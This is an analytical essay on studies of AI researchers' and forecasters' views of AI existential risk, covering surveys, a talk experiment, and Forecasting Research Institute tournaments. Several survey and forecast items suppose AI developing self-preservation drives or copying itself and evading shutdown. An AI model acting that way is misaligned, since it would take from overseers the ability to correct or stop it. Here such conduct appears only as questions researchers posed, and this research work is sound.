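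### How Field measured familiarity with AI safety

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% of the 671 AI researchers who answered the question said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been thinking of the general public rather than their colleagues. Field takes nearly the opposite view and blames much of the scepticism about these risks on unfamiliarity with safety research.

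Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and about 10% took part. Participants rated how well they knew four machine-learning terms and four AI safety terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it | Knew a fair amount or knew it well |
|---|---|---|---|
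| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

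The paper's abstract understates the experts' familiarity with instrumental convergence by saying that only 21% "had heard of" it. The table shows that 21% knew the concept fairly well or well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing more.

Many of the experts were also unfamiliar with some machine-learning terms. All of them knew something about machine-learning algorithms, but 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine-learning theory, and 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields. Not recognising a specialist AI safety term is weak evidence that someone doesn't understand the risk, just as these gaps are weak evidence that the experts don't understand machine learning.

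### Two views of AI

Before participants read anything about AI safety, Field also asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These ratings measure attitudes to AI risk and can't be converted into a p(doom).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
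| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
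| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

The safety researchers' averages look very different from the others, but they come from a handful of people. Field gives the safety researchers' share as 9.3%, which would be about ten of the 111 participants. However, the published shares for each type of job fit a total of 86 answers, eight of them from safety researchers, and the averages fit seven people (1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). With so few people, one or two different volunteers could have noticeably changed an average.

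Field found a "controllable tool" cluster and an "uncontrollable agent" cluster of opinions in these answers. People with the tool view tend to think that the risks of AI are overstated, that it will have no goals of its own and that we can switch it off. They also want AGI sooner and know less about AI safety. People with the agent view expect AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they favour caution.

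The evidence for the clusters is that answers to some statements correlated with answers to others, which shows that certain opinions tend to go together but not that people divide into two camps. If half the experts had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5, the standard deviation (a measure of how far answers spread around their average) would have been 2. An even spread across the five options would have given about 1.4. The standard deviations for Field's nine statements were between 1.03 and 1.32, so many people must have given moderate answers. The tool and agent views may be two ends of a continuous range, with most experts somewhere between them.

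### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field found that people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. In the conclusion, Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but this correlation was only −0.23. Familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of 0.23). With a sample of 111, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05, which is almost nothing, to −0.40.

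Only 15% of the people familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of everyone else. But the familiar group contained only about 26 people, so 15% is about four of them. The group probably included most of the safety researchers. If there were seven safety researchers, their average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed with the statement. Leaving out seven people who didn't agree would raise the share to about 21%. That is still well below 41%, so the safety researchers don't account for the whole difference, but only about 19 people would remain in the familiar group.

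Academics and safety researchers disagreed less about instrumental convergence than about other claims, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the idea doesn't explain experts' scepticism. On the closest statement, that self-preservation drives will emerge, academics averaged 3.35 and safety researchers 3.71. The gap was more than four times as large on whether we can always turn off AIs and on whether the risks are overstated. Overall, 51% of participants agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, even though 63% had at most heard of the term "instrumental convergence". Many evidently accepted the idea without being familiar with the term, but still doubted that it would lead to a catastrophe.

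Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. Reading about AI safety may make people worried, or worried people may read about AI safety, and some of them choose it as a career. Most of Field's safety researchers came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey, and its members had probably learned the vocabulary there or earlier. Field acknowledges that people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer the survey.

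The survey also gives a reason to doubt that experts can be ranked by how much they know, since both sides can point to a kind of expertise that the other has less of. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. Field suggests that this is because they worry about future superintelligent systems rather than the failures of existing ones. A sceptic could use the same result to argue that the worried participants don't understand the technology. Such a small difference doesn't support either reading well.

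### The reading experiment

Field's survey included an experiment that tests the unfamiliarity explanation more directly. If sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't seen the arguments, reading those arguments should make them less sceptical. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings, then asked again for their views on the nine statements.

One reading, an excerpt from *Myths and Moonshine* by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, explained why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals. Another came from *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future. A third, Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, warns about other technologies as well. For comparison, some participants read a Wired article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which didn't mention AGI or human extinction.

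The 87 people who continued past the readings became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The choice of reading made no clear difference either, although participants rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing. Field interprets this stability as a sign of firm worldviews and suggests that people may be defensive.

The experiment does little to support the idea that ignorance causes scepticism, but it can't rule it out. Participants read for less than five minutes, and only about 22 people read each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The 24 people who had dropped out by then may also have been the least interested in the subject, or the most annoyed by it.

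Some participants explained why they rejected what they had read. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future by extending a line on a graph, and pointed out that transistors can't keep shrinking for ever. Either a defensive person or a careful scientist who found the text unconvincing might say these things.

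### An audience before and after a talk

Kestin and Soares (2026) tested a longer and more forceful presentation in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

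Kestin and Soares asked the audience the general AI Impacts question before and after the event, but told them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, such as 5–20% or 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. About 180 people attended, and the average estimate among the 89 who completed both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

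The people who said they had known the least beforehand changed their views the most. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
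| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but they call the result tentative. Two people each moving down one range in the middle of the scale would be enough to produce the group's average fall of 4 points. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people with "a great deal" of familiarity, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so (0.78^10), so the difference between the two groups could easily be luck.

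The correlation between familiarity and change across the whole audience (−0.38) is more reliable, but Kestin and Soares waited until after the event to ask people how much they had known beforehand. People who had just changed their minds might have decided they hadn't known much, while those who were unmoved might have felt they had heard it all before. Either response would strengthen the correlation, even if both groups had known the same amount.

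Soares gave the talk and was an author of the study, so he had an interest in finding that his talk was persuasive. The answers were anonymous, but people who had just heard him speak may have felt some pressure to report a higher number. The "experts" rated their own knowledge of the arguments, which is not the same as expertise in machine learning. Only eight of the 89 participants were faculty members or academic researchers of any kind.

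Before the event, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. This differs from Field's finding and from the AI Impacts result about people who had thought more, but the audience was unusual. People who attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be worried already, however much they know about the subject. Sceptics may have stayed away whether they were well informed or not, which would hide a correlation that exists among AI researchers generally.

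After the event, people who knew more tended to give lower estimates (a correlation of −0.25). The least familiar group in the table had moved up by 12 points on average and the experts had moved down by 4, so a gap of about 16 points opened between groups that had started at a similar level. Motivated reasoning isn't needed to explain why their averages polarised after everyone heard the same evidence. The hour of arguments was mostly new to the newcomers, but probably not to the experts.

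Confidence also rose, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale among people who had known only a little and by 0.3 points across the whole audience. An hour at a public event can therefore leave relative newcomers with higher estimates and more confidence in them.

### Direction, extremity and resistance to change

A link between knowledge and concern can arise in different ways. Suppose three people who know little about AI risk put it at 2%, 5% and 10%. The table compares them with two imaginary groups who know more.

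| Group | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Less informed | 2%, 5%, 10% | About 6% |
| Better informed and more worried | 10%, 25%, 40% | 25% |
| Better informed and further apart | 0.1%, 5%, 70% | About 25% |

The two better-informed groups have the same average, so a survey that reported only averages would show in both cases that better-informed people are more concerned. In the "more worried" group, everyone has moved towards greater concern and the spread in log-odds has hardly changed. Only the "further apart" group fits the idea that expertise helps people on both sides defend what they already believe.

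Modest but fairly consistent evidence suggests that AI researchers who have thought more about AI risk, or who know more AI safety vocabulary, tend to be more worried about it. General seniority makes little difference, and researchers who know more about machine learning may be slightly less worried. These patterns don't show that learning about the risk makes people worried, since worried people have more reason to learn about it.

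There is much less evidence on extremity. If knowledge made both sides more extreme, well-informed sceptics should be more sceptical than poorly informed ones. Testing this requires enough sceptics who know the safety literature well, and Field's sample had very few. Only about four people were familiar with scalable oversight and still thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI. The AI Impacts surveys are large enough for a better test. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so other researchers could check whether estimates are more spread out in log-odds among people who have thought more about the risk.

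Resistance to change is a separate question. The results from the Harvard audience suggest that people who know the arguments move less when they hear them, while Field's participants hardly moved even though most knew little about instrumental convergence. The difference may come from the length of the presentation or from the audience, since people at a book talk have chosen to listen and people who answer a survey about AI may not want to be persuaded. Neither study shows that experts are closed-minded, because someone who has already taken an argument into account has no reason to change their estimate when they hear it again. A fair test would have to give experts evidence or arguments they haven't already considered.

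## Does long, paid debate bring forecasters of AI risk together?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two long projects in which people weighed opposing arguments. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament for 169 forecasters. In 2023 it paid 22 people with opposing views of AI risk to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. Neither project brought the two sides close together.

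### The 2022 tournament

Most forecasting tournaments ask about events in the next year or two and reward accurate forecasters. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that this format suits threats to humanity badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Forecasters also couldn't be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, since no one would survive it.

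FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get round these problems. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that policy debates already depend on forecasts of these risks, but that people rarely state them. He and his colleagues wanted experts and accurate forecasters to put their forecasts on record.

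According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 of the participants were superforecasters and 89 were experts. Other accounts reverse these numbers. The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers combined the two groups, and in the last, each team read another team's arguments. FRI offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a financial reason to share their best arguments.

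Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI.

| Event caused by AI before 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The median expert gave a probability of AI catastrophe nearly six times as high as the median superforecaster did. Experts also gave higher probabilities of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the gap was much larger for AI. The two groups were closer on the near future. For example, the median expert expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035.

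Few participants in the tournament changed their minds, even among the most active, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) also describes the convergence as minimal. The tournament therefore left participants still disagreeing but did not polarise them.

### Predicting other people's predictions

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then, so the organisers also asked participants to predict what other participants would say, which they could check as soon as the tournament ended. They called skill at this task intersubjective accuracy. There is some evidence that people who are good at it also make good short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether they make better forecasts for 2100.

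Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, not only AI. This correlation could appear even if no participant had any skill, so it doesn't show that the better forecasters were less worried.

Suppose 80 forecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.5% and 20 put it at 20%, so the median is 0.5%. If every forecaster assumes that others think as they do, the 80 will predict the median perfectly and the 20 will guess far too high. Low estimates would then correlate with intersubjective accuracy only because they were common. If most of the group were worried instead, the same assumption would make the worried forecasters look more skilful.

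*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range estimates of it, so many worried participants misjudged how unusual their views were. Someone who thinks most informed people agree with them has less reason to doubt themselves. This mistake could arise without wishful thinking, since a safety researcher who spends all day with other safety researchers will hear high estimates more often than low ones.

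The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked how the tournament's short-range forecasts turned out. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between the accuracy of those forecasts and forecasters' beliefs about existential risk, so the available track records don't favour either side.

### Why the arguments failed to persuade

Karger and his colleagues find the failure to converge puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They find it less puzzling if participants had limited reasoning ability and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially where they ran little risk of an embarrassing mistake. Predicting a catastrophe by 2100 carries less of that risk than predicting a breakthrough by next year, because the forecast can't be proved wrong for decades. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme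 forecasts about the long run but not the short run, as this explanation would predict.

The explanation resembles Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, but people may also look for confirming evidence simply because they find their existing view plausible.

The difference between short-range and long-range forecasts could also have arisen without any bias, because the effects of a modest disagreement about the pace of progress can grow over time. Suppose one person expects some AI ability to grow by 30% a year and another expects 50%. After two years, the second person's forecast is only a third higher than the first's. After 30 years it is about 73 times as high.

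Extreme scepticism is also hard to see in percentage points. A fair test of whether forecasters become more extreme when they can't be proved wrong would therefore have to use log-odds for both high and low forecasts.

Some critics had a simpler explanation, that the debate had not been good enough. Rosenberg and colleagues quote several of them. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, while also discussing a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote in his account of the tournament that team engagement seemed to fall off over time. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The tournament did include established AI researchers, but he may never have been on a team with one.

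### Eight weeks of argument

FRI designed its 2023 project partly to test whether these critics were right. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

The sceptical group had 11 members, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned group, Rosenberg and colleagues wanted 11 people who were likely to put the risk of an AI catastrophe above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded the project and also funds AI safety work. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

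Because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, the project can't show how far apart AI experts are in general. It left out experts with moderate views, who might have been the easiest to persuade. Recruitment by referral may also have favoured people who were used to arguing for concern. They would make that case well, but they might be harder to persuade than a typical safety researcher.

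The sceptics worked on the project for a median of 80 hours, compared with 31 for the concerned group. Everyone received hourly pay for up to ten hours a week. The researchers gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk, much of it recommended by Open Philanthropy staff, and most sceptics attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts. The project was therefore a better test of whether a thorough case for concern would persuade the sceptics than of whether a thorough sceptical case would reassure the concerned group.

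Members of the two groups argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened a few times when forum exchanges became combative.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

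| Group | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, at the start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, at the end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, at the start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, at the end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' median estimates shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, but only by about 8% in log-odds. At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group.

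Individual estimates moved more than the medians did. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

The debate may have caused little of this movement. The project ran in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, when governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave this growing attention as the reason, including one who went from 60% to 30%. Only one mentioned a point about the argument itself, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. The project had no comparison group that didn't debate, so we can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news.

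These participants moved towards their opponents' view in response to news about regulation, which they could easily have dismissed as too little, too late. That counts against the idea that they were determined to defend their high estimates. It doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, since people who fear a catastrophe presumably also want to hear that governments are trying to prevent one.

Opponents in other fields don't often end up agreeing either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with opponents on joint research reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars were not AI experts, and many had the advantage of new experimental results to argue over, whereas no experiment could settle what AI will do by 2100.

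### Did the two sides understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues examined four possible reasons for the remaining disagreement. The two sides might not have understood each other, or they might have differed in their expectations for the next few years, their expectations for the distant future, or their general views of the world.

To test how well the two sides understood each other, the researchers asked everyone at the end of the project for the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' answers matched well. Sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Concerned participants listed the same points for the sceptics' case. The sceptics could also explain why progress was fast, why alignment might be hard, and why competition could make AI developers careless.

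In one notable mismatch, the sceptics were much more likely than the concerned participants to say that the need for caution about extreme dangers, even unlikely ones, was a good argument for concern. Many concerned participants didn't think the danger was unlikely.

The researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, while one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Even so, the exercise makes it hard to argue that the two sides disagreed mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments.

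The sceptics had spent about two working weeks on the question and could state the case for concern, yet their median forecast had barely moved. This weakens the claim that unfamiliarity causes scepticism, at least for these sceptics. But understanding an opponent's argument doesn't prevent motivated reasoning. A skilled lawyer can summarise the other side's case accurately and still look only for its weaknesses.

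### The search for a crux

If two people disagree about 2100 because they expect different things to happen by 2030, they should be able to find a crux, a question that would soon settle part of their disagreement. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. They turned 33 of these into questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

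For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what they would think of the risk if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much a person could expect to learn from the answer, which they called the value of information. If C is the possible event and U is an existential catastrophe, the calculation is:

Value of information = P(C) × D[P(U given C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U given not C), P(U)]

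D[q, p] measures how far a new probability q is from an old probability p. It equals q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)), with logarithms to base 10. The formula weights each possible change of mind by its probability, so a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen gets a low score.

In the researchers' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The question's value of information, a measure of how much she can expect to learn from the answer, is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether a catastrophe would happen would score about 0.217, so this question would give her about 2% of the most she could learn. That made it one of the better questions for someone with her views.

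The table shows the median answers to some of the questions. Before considering any of these events, the concerned group gave a median estimate of 25% for the risk, and the sceptics gave 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens: concerned / sceptics | Risk estimate if it happens: concerned / sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% |
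| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% |

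The event in the first row was the best crux for bringing the groups together. It depends on findings by METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 could expect this question to reduce their disagreement more than any other.

Even so, learning whether METR had found the dangerous abilities would not reduce the disagreement by much. The researchers illustrate this with two participants they call Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so they would disagree more. If it didn't, Yael would come down to 19.4% and they would disagree less. Their combined estimate of the chance that METR finds the abilities is about 22%. Weighted by that probability,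 the average gap after 2030 is about one percentage point smaller than the original 22.7. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, the reduction is about 5%.

The question would therefore narrow the disagreement mainly by reassuring the worried if METR doesn't find the abilities. Sceptics would become ten times as worried if it did, but they thought there was only a 1% chance of that.

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, because the average of their possible future estimates has to equal their present one. Their expected change of mind must be small whatever the question, so the 5% figure doesn't mean that events before 2030 are irrelevant. The researchers also looked at each event separately, although several surprises together might change people's minds more than any one of them.

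People's forecasts of their own future opinions may not be reliable either. One question was about whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median risk estimate if this happened was 37%. In the version they considered for about an hour, it was 17%, and they had come to see the event as a good sign rather than a bad one. Concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

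These answers can't show whether someone would treat any outcome as support for their view. Such a person might raise their estimate if METR found dangerous abilities, and also raise it if METR found none, reasoning that the systems were hiding them. The researchers asked forecasters only for their estimate if the event happened. They then calculated the estimate for if it didn't, so when one was above the forecaster's overall estimate, the other had to be below it.

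### Events that people interpreted differently

Some events would push the groups further apart, or divide people within the same group. The clearest example is a year of global economic growth above 15% before 2070. Concerned participants put the chance at 15% to 75%, and sceptics at 0.1% to 11.2%. People on the same side also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Across both groups, ten participants said it would increase the risk, eight said it would reduce it and four said it would make no difference.

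Some thought that an AI that could transform the economy could also destroy it. Others thought that if people could get so much useful work out of AI, they must have learned to control it. In the concerned group, five members expected higher risk and six expected lower.

People with similar conclusions and many of the same colleagues interpreted the evidence in opposite ways because they had different ideas of how an AI-driven economy would work. This makes it harder to treat conflicting interpretations as a sign of group loyalty. If people interpreted evidence mainly to support their side, members of the same group should usually interpret it the same way.

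### Whose change of mind would matter

Apart from the question about economic growth by 2070, the most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would reach 5% for AI extinction, and for concerned participants, whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Those halved estimates would cut the concerned group's median from 25% to 6% but make no difference to the median sceptic. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

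Rosenberg and colleagues' preferred explanation is that people may expect anything strong enough to persuade peers whose judgement they trust to persuade them too. The pattern also looks like the kind of group loyalty that identity-protective cognition would produce, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate their explanation from a wish to conform.

The result follows partly from the questions themselves. If the typical superforecaster raises their estimate to 5% by 2030, a sceptic who is a superforecaster has a good chance of being among those who did so. That sceptic would naturally expect to be more worried in a world where most superforecasters were.

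The questions also don't measure each group's trust in the other equally well. Both are about people moving towards the opposing view. If alignment researchers become less worried, they move towards the sceptics, who have little room to lower an estimate of 0.1%. A better test of trust would be to ask sceptics how they would react if alignment researchers became even more worried, and to ask the concerned group how they would react if superforecasters became even less worried. The study tested neither question.

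The answers show that a public change of mind by one side's leading figures would do little to end the argument. In the analysis, the question about alignment researchers was the most likely to increase disagreement. If alignment researchers kept their estimates, as most participants expected, the concerned group would become more worried and most sceptics would not change their views.

### Near-agreement over a thousand years

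The two groups were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, which included human extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. Both groups also thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group.

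| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians, so they don't add up to 100%. The last row gives total risks of 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The groups differ most on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said this would never happen.

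The two groups agree less than their similar totals suggest, because each total combines very different outcomes. The median forecast for extinction caused intentionally by an AI before 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics. But sceptics thought a large fall in well-being caused by human misuse of AI was slightly more likely than the concerned group did, at 4% against 2%. Forecasts for the year 3023 may also reflect little more than uncertainty.

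Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk was a high risk. These answers don't fit a simple account in which the sceptics are in denial and want to believe that AI is harmless. A sceptic who wanted to avoid unwelcome conclusions might still find it easier to accept a disaster in the 24th century than one in their own lifetime.

The groups still disagreed widely when the question didn't depend on whether a few people would survive. When asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, sceptics gave a median of 1% and the other group gave 32%. Sceptics did think this more likely than an existential catastrophe.

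### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that many of the arguments were really about how to predict anything unprecedented. Sceptics usually started by observing that the world changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future tend to fail. Concerned participants pointed out that humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many less intelligent ones. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will kill everyone or that people will survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

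One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success" and the concerned group's as "default-failure". Sceptics list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with what would have to go right for humanity to survive.

Suppose extinction requires four independent failures, each with a 30% chance. The risk is then 0.3^4, or less than 1%. If survival instead requires four independent successes, each with an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the risk is about 59%. These numbers are invented, but none is extreme, and a forecaster could make either calculation without wanting a particular answer. Almost all of the difference comes from deciding which outcome needs a long list of conditions.

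People could choose the method that gives the answer they want. But they may also prefer slow, ordinary futures to dramatic theories out of a general habit they bring to AI from other subjects. In the tournament, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every cause of extinction, which offers some support for this. The gap was much larger for AI, however, which suggests that a general habit is not the whole explanation.

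Rosenberg and colleagues say they don't know why people's initial views differ so much. They suggest that knowledge of AI, professional training, personality and social incentives may all contribute, and they cite Kunda's work among research on possible causes unrelated to evidence. They didn't test participants' personality, need for closure or motivated reasoning. The results of such tests would have been hard to interpret anyway, because nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the concerned group came largely through referrals. A difference in personality between the groups might reflect what it takes to become a superforecaster or earn a recommendation, rather than what makes someone worry about AI.

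## Do forecasters revise their views when AI progress surprises them?

Someone who hears a new argument and keeps the same estimate may be stubborn, or the argument may have been weak. Events are harder to dismiss, because once an AI system has reached a certain score, both camps face the same result and anyone can look up what each of them predicted. Researchers can also count how often forecasters expected too much or too little progress. A forecaster who wanted AI to be harmless might keep underestimating it, while one who wanted to be proved right about the danger might keep overestimating it.

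One surprise is weak evidence of bias, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Errors suggest bias only when there are many of them, on questions that don't all depend on the same thing.

### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on these. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

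Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

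The experts came closer on all four. If the outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters' (the product of the four ratios). But the same advances in language models probably contributed to all four outcomes, so these are closer to one surprise than to four, and the experts' real advantage is much smaller.

Participants' accuracy across all 38 questions was unrelated to their long-term risk estimates. But the questions also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so a sceptic who did badly on the AI questions could have made up for it on the others. Correlating risk estimates with accuracy on the AI questions alone would be a better test of whether sceptics about the risk also underestimate the technology.

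### Was the underestimation motivated?

Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, although the experts were more worried that AI might kill everyone. A wish to believe that AI is harmless therefore can't easily explain the mistake they shared.

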